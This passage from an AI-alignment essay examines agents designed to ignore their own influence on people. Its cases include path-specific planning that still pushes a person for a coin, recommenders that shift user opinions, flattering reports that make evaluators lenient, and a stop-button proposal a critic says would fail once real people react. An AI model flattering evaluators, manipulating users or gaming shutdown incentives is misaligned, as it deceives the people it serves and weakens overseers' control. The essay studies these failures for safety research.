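| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
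|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Earns 1, game ends | Earns 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Earns 10, game ends |
| Push the person | They fall in, earns 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10. In the path-specific agent's planning model, the person stays on the path even if pushed, so pushing them and taking the short path would earn nothing. The agent therefore takes the long path and earns 1.

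Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific one scored 1. In a game this simple, the designers could train on the penalty. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

Because the agent updates the person's position before each decision, it takes the short path if the person has already fallen in. The version that acts at random a tenth of the time therefore averaged 1.43, or 0.9 including the penalty.

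The planning model wrongly predicts that the person will still be on the path after a push. This error does no harm as long as the agent has no other reason to push. But suppose a push also shakes loose a coin worth half a point. In the planning model, pushing and then taking the long path earns 1.5, while taking the long path without pushing earns 1. So the agent pushes, sees that the person is now in the river, and takes the short path for a real total of 10.5, which is what it would have done if it had planned to clear the path.

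Koen Holtman gives an example in which the edit works as intended. A recommender plans a series of five posts, and the user leaves the site at the first link they don't click. They click each link to a cat post with a 50% chance. They click the first link to a panda post with only a 40% chance, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click every later panda link. The expected number of clicks is:

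| Plan | If opinions can change | If opinions stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent shows the pandas, while an agent that plans with fixed opinions shows the cats. Holtman describes the second agent's planning as a kind of short-sightedness that makes it invest too little in changing the user's mind. He adds that if every available post changes opinions, the agent will change them however it chooses.

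### Asking a learned scorer about a reader it has never seen

Both experiments used simulators, which produce an output for any combination of inputs. Outside a simulator, the agent or its designers usually have to learn the score equation from data. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised an objection about this step when they criticized a design by Carey and colleagues, in which a recommender chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions had not changed.

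In Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, the losing player can buy a longsword or a more expensive weapon that is no better. If the expensive weapon is just a flashier sword, the choice of opponent affects only how the player rates the two swords, so only that rating can explain why players buy the expensive one. Restoring the original rating gives the correct prediction that the player buys the cheaper sword.

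With the mace, however, the player's knowledge changes along with the rating. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's rating | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equally good | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | 20 |
| Mace, original rating restored | Mace | Equally good | Never observed |

A scorer that attributes the extra 15 to the rating predicts 5 in the last row, and the edit works. One that attributes it to the player's knowledge predicts 20, and the edit has no effect. Some standard learning methods would split the credit evenly between two features that always occur together, and predict 12.5. The agent would still arrange the match against the mace, because 12.5 is more than 5. It would do so if the scorer gave the player's knowledge any positive weight.

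Data on the missing combination would help, but the few players who provide it may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then base its treatment of every player on the artist, much as the mediation formula used skimmers to stand in for careful readers.

The designers agreed that an agent with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect, especially if that thing is statistically related to the agent's reward. They now use the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player.

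Holtman thought the example was drawn strangely because it has no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase, although an opponent who stole the player's belongings would make them buy replacements. He also suggested restoring both the player's knowledge and their rating to their original values. The scorer then predicts 5 for either match. But if designers keep doing this for everything related to the rating, the agent becomes steadily worse at its job. Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be easier.

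An evaluator cannot use his remedy, because they must keep their knowledge of the report to mark it. When all readers are careful, several score equations fit their marks of 6 and 9 equally well. A scorer that attributes half the difference to the report and half to the standards gives the flattering report 7.5 from a strict reader, so the agent flatters.

Carey and colleagues suggested learning from data in which each user sees only one post, so no earlier post has changed that user's opinions. Holtman thinks this would work but would leave far less data to learn from. The method would help with an evaluator who becomes lenient only after marking a report, but not with one who becomes lenient while reading it.

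Tests of reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences between responses, also give reason for caution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar kinds of prompts and responses to 65.69% when the researchers replaced some of the words in the responses at random. The survey also cites reward models that were less accurate on competition mathematics problems than on ordinary ones, and evidence that scores vary more on unfamiliar data. The researchers knew the right answers in all of these tests, but nobody has a right answer for how a reader who was flattered and stayed strict would score a response.

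*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, good accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the details of training.

Designers can at least look for cases where the data don't determine the score. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) argues that fixed test sets cover too few cases, and instead searches for the cases where reward models disagree most. Designers could similarly train several scorers on the same marks and have each score the case of the flattered strict reader. If the scores ranged from 4 to 9, the data would not have settled the question. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the data had settled it, since all the scorers might divide the credit in the same way even if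 the data allowed other divisions.

They could also add examples that separate the features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in preference models, including a preference for long or sycophantic answers, to the training data and reduces them with targeted counterfactual examples. "Counterfactual" here means an altered text that someone can read and compare with the original. Such examples can teach a scorer to give less credit for compliments, but they don't show how a reader would have marked the compliments if that reader had stayed strict.

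### Training among people who never react

Designers can also put the edited people into the agent's training environment, so that the agent interacts with them as well as being scored by them. *Stop button*, an online proposal for an AI that lets people turn it off, works this way. The AI trains in a simulated world where the designers swap in one of two models of people. In one, people want to stop the AI whatever it does, and it earns B if the button gets pressed and it shuts down. In the other, nobody ever wants to stop it, and it earns V for its ordinary task. It maximizes the sum

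$$U=B_s+V_f$$

where s and f stand for the two versions of the world. Nothing the AI does can change what these people want, so it has nothing to gain by frightening or reassuring them. The proposal acknowledges one risk, which is that the substitute people might behave unnaturally. The AI might then shut down only for someone who behaved in the same odd way.

In the discussion of *Stop button*, a critic objected that real people do react to the AI's actions. The critic argued that "your training guarantees melt away" once the AI is in use and sees that people's wish to stop it depends on what it does, which was never true in training.

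The proposer answered that training can't teach the AI to act frighteningly if doing so never changes its reward. The critic thought this argument was flawed because it would also show that humans could not have invented condoms. Evolution rewarded general problem-solving and a liking for sex, and people later combined the two to invent condoms, which evolution had never rewarded. An AI trained on many tasks might similarly learn to find out what is going on around it, and apply that skill to people even if this training never rewarded it for doing so.

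The proposer later agreed that they had underestimated the problem, but thought a neural network could learn an exception for people's wish to stop it. The critic doubted that a highly capable AI would leave such a strange exception unexplained. An AI that kept the false assumption could also lose money to anyone who bet that people would want to stop it once it began acting frighteningly.

The proposer also pointed out that a stop button limits the damage, because the AI should shut down soon after someone tries to stop it. An agent that writes reports has no such limit. After the first reader becomes lenient, thousands more may follow, and the agent will be in unfamiliar conditions with all of them.

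The critic's point is weaker against the simulated recommender, where the users really did change and only the score used for copying was edited. Networks trained that way have already been exposed to users who react to them. The drawback is that an agent trained this way can also learn how flattery affects users.

### What a capable agent already knows about people

The critic assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would work out how people really respond. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something similar for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals over several steps. The behaviour of any such agent contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. By a model they mean the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. (Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models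 for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined.)

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of choices. Suppose each flattering report has an 80% chance of making a reader lenient, and the agent will flatter ten readers. We ask it to choose, by its first action, between two goals: that more than k of them become lenient, or that at most k do. The chance of more than seven is 68%, and the chance of more than eight is 38%. A competent agent therefore chooses the first goal when k = 7 and the second when k = 8, from which we can infer that each report's chance of making a reader lenient is close to 80%.

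If P is the true probability and $\hat P$ the reconstructed one, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With n = 101 and δ = 0, a probability of 0.8 is estimated to within 0.06. For a probability of 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Even a good agent may therefore have learned little about rare reactions.

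In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and agents that are good at a much smaller set of goals.

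Richens and colleagues show, however, that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal even though its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities. An agent that only ever writes one report and receives a score could learn to write plainly without learning how flattery affects readers. But a general-purpose assistant that also carries out long tasks with people probably has to learn a good deal about how they react, whatever scores it gets for its reports.

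The theorem does not imply that the agent knows anything about the imagined evaluator. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but no agent can reach a state in which a careful evaluator has seen flattery and stayed strict. So a capable agent may accurately model the influence it is supposed to ignore without having a reliable model of how the imagined evaluator would score it.

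Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts consistently on a mistaken model, in which case the same choices reveal that model. If an agent plans as if readers never become lenient, it will always choose "at most k", even when k is 0. Designers would learn from this that the edit affects the agent's plans, but not whether the agent believes the edit, because the theorem concerns what a policy encodes and not what the agent knows.

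### After a result the model rules out

The agent's belief or disbelief in the edit matters most when a real reader does something the edited model rules out. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that choose actions based on uncertain beliefs about which causal model is right. Its framework specifies what the agent would believe after each possible observation, including those to which the agent gave zero probability, where the usual rule for updating probabilities would divide by zero.

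One of their examples is a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects the bounty to be worth −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing. But people start breeding snakes for the money, some of the snakes escape, and the result is worth −5. The governor's model can't explain the increase in snakes, so the governor adopts a new model that includes the breeding and withdraws the bounty.

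In another example, a tribe prays before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as they expected, so they never learn that it would have risen anyway. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's best action, given its beliefs, never produces evidence that changes those beliefs.

An agent that truly believed readers always stay strict could be in the same position as the tribe. It would expect 6 for a plain report and 4 for a flattering one, so it would write plainly and get 6 every time. Its false belief would last as long as it never flattered anyone.

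If the agent accidentally included even one compliment, a careful reader could become lenient and give the report a 9, which the agent had thought impossible. Like the governor, the agent would then have to adopt a new model, most obviously the true one, in which flattery works. If it maximized the marks it expected under that model, it would start to flatter. Correcting the mistake helps the governor make better decisions, but it would remove the agent's reason to be honest.

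The agent might even go looking for the surprise. Halpern and colleagues also describe agents that know their models may be incomplete, and that give some value, v*, to discovering something they can't foresee. Suppose our agent sees a 10% chance that flattery would produce such a discovery and no chance that plain writing would. If we ignore later reports, flattery is worth

$$0.1\,v^*+0.9\times 4$$

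This is more than 6 if v* is above 24. An agent with many reports ahead of it might well have a v* that high, since v* includes the value of everything the agent could do later with a better model.

Evidence doesn't always settle an agent's beliefs, either. In another example, two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent considers only two models. In each model, one action succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, and the models disagree about which is which. Whichever action the agent chooses, it eventually sees a success rate of 50%, decides the other action is better, and switches, so it keeps switching forever. An agent whose edited model leaves out the real cause of its scores could likewise keep changing its style without ever finding that cause.

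Designers can avoid these particular failures by making the edit a rule for choosing actions rather than a belief, as LCDT does. A mark of 9 would then not surprise the agent and overturn its model. This seems to me clearly better than relying on ignorance, although the agent would still push someone off the path for a coin.

Designers may find it hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which kind of agent they have. One that believes readers stay strict, one that knows they don't but acts as if they do, and one that has only picked up a habit of writing plainly could all submit the same reports in training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on what the past behaviour of an agent guided by a world model can reveal about how it will act in new environments. Plain reports written for readers who never reacted may therefore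 be poor evidence of what the agent will write for readers who do.
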